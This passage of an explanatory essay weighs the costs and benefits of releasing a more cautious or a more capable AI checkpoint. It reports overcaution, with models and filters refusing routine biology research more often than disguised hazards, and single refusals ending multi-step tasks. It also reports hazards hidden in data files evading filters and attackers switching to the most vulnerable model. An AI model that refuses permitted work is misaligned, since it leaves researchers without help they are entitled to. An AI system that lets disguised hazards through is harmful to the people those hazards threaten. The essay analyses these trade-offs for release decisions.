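Refused requests are easy to undercount because they usually leave no visible harm. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

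One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that only the attached file identified as a toxin. The results suggest that safeguards were reacting to alarming words instead of the biology. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%, so choosing another checkpoint would hardly have helped.

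Models that refuse more often aren't necessarily better at detecting dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. It scored how well each model told the prompts apart by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score but ranked only seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dangerous targets, so its extra refusals blocked harmless requests without any matching benefit.

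Weidener and colleagues also point out that one refusal can stop an entire research task. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, and any refusal ends the task, it has a 64% chance of not finishing. A test of single prompts would measure only the 5% refusal rate.

These losses should count in the choice, but they don't always favour the less cautious checkpoint. A lab can reduce them by making the model more cautious with some users than with others. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified scientists should have a different standard from a public chatbot. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Verification takes effort, however, and will exclude some legitimate researchers.

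### Harms that a more capable model would have prevented

A weaker model can also cause severe harm by failing to help. One task in Plaut's study is to send a fire crew to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses. Hacking skills also have defensive uses. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Defenders therefore also lost something when Moonshot removed such skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

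The break-even calculation can include this by subtracting the harms that only the more capable candidate would have prevented. If that candidate prevents one extra severe harm in every two million conversations, choosing the safer candidate avoids a net 50 severe harms in 100 million conversations instead of 100, and the break-even harm doubles to $20,000. If the more capable candidate prevents more than one extra severe harm per million conversations, it is the safer of the two.

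This is a good reason to test for harmful omissions, but a higher mean score isn't enough to show that a model prevents disasters, because the extra points might come from mathematics questions. If the benefit is concentrated among defenders or doctors, the lab could give them restricted access to the more capable candidate and release the other to everyone else.

### Users who move to a less careful developer

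Caution at one company may simply send users elsewhere. Suppose the safer candidate fails once per million conversations, the more capable one twice, and a careless rival's model ten times. If a share *m* of use moves to the rival because of the safer release, the overall rate is

(1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × 10 = 1 + 9*m* failures per million

This exceeds 2 when *m* is more than about 11%, so above that point the cautious choice causes more failures than it prevents. If the rival's model fails only three times per million, half of all use would have to move to reach that point.

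Users can switch to less restricted models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when British and American government evaluators tested it. Attackers have the most reason to switch. Knight and colleagues calculated a risk score of 14.09 for the most resistant of their 26 models. The score rose to 89.0 for someone who could use whichever model was most vulnerable to each prompt, so one company's refusals did little to stop a determined attacker.

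But that argument applies only to deliberate misuse. If a model deletes files or gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, a safer candidate protects everyone who stays with it. Most users are unlikely to leave over a point or two of average score. A less restricted model may also be less capable. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

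Every developer can use the same argument against its competitors, and if they all do, nobody is cautious. Moonshot's approach partly avoids this. It said it did not want its open release to be better at hacking than the models already freely available. On Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, below the 85.7% of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is open. This kind of limit prevents a company from making things worse, but it loosens whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model.

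### The cost of waiting

Instead of releasing a weaker model, a lab can keep its current model in service and spend more time making the better model safe. If people have 100 million conversations a day, and the better model is worth one cent more per conversation than the current one, each day of delay costs $1 million.

If two weeks of extra training cut the new model's failure rate from two per million to one without reducing its capability, the delay costs $14 million and avoids 100 failures a day after release. Over 180 days, that is 18,000 failures, so the delay is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $780. This threshold is far below the $10,000 in the first example because users lose the extra cent for only two weeks, whereas with a permanently weaker model they lose it for as long as the model is in service.

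The current model's failures can add to the harm of waiting. If it fails four times per million, keeping it for two more weeks causes 2,800 more failures than releasing the new model immediately, and the break-even harm rises to about $920. Waiting is a bad choice if the current model is much more dangerous, if the extra training doesn't work, or if a newer model will soon replace this one. A delay can also last longer than two weeks. OpenAI took about seven weeks to follow the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with another flagship.

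A staged release reduces what is lost by waiting, because some users get the model early. The lab learns from their use before it expands access, though a small trial will mostly reveal the more common failures.

### Using different candidates for different tasks

The lab can use different candidates for different conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations are on risky subjects and account for 90% of severe failures with either candidate. If the lab sends only those conversations to the safer candidate, it avoids 90 of the 100 failures in the first example and loses $10,000 of benefit instead of $1 million. The break-even harm falls from $10,000 to about $110.

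This assumes that the lab can recognise every risky conversation. If its classifier misses half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the lab avoids only about 45 failures and loses about $55,000 of benefit. The break-even harm is then about $1,200 per failure, still much lower than if the safer candidate handled every conversation.

The conversations that the classifier misses may be the most dangerous ones, because attackers disguise their requests. In the biology tests, filters often blocked harmless work that contained alarming words and let through hazards hidden in data files. The more capable candidate would respond to whatever the classifier missed, so it would still have to meet its own safety limit.
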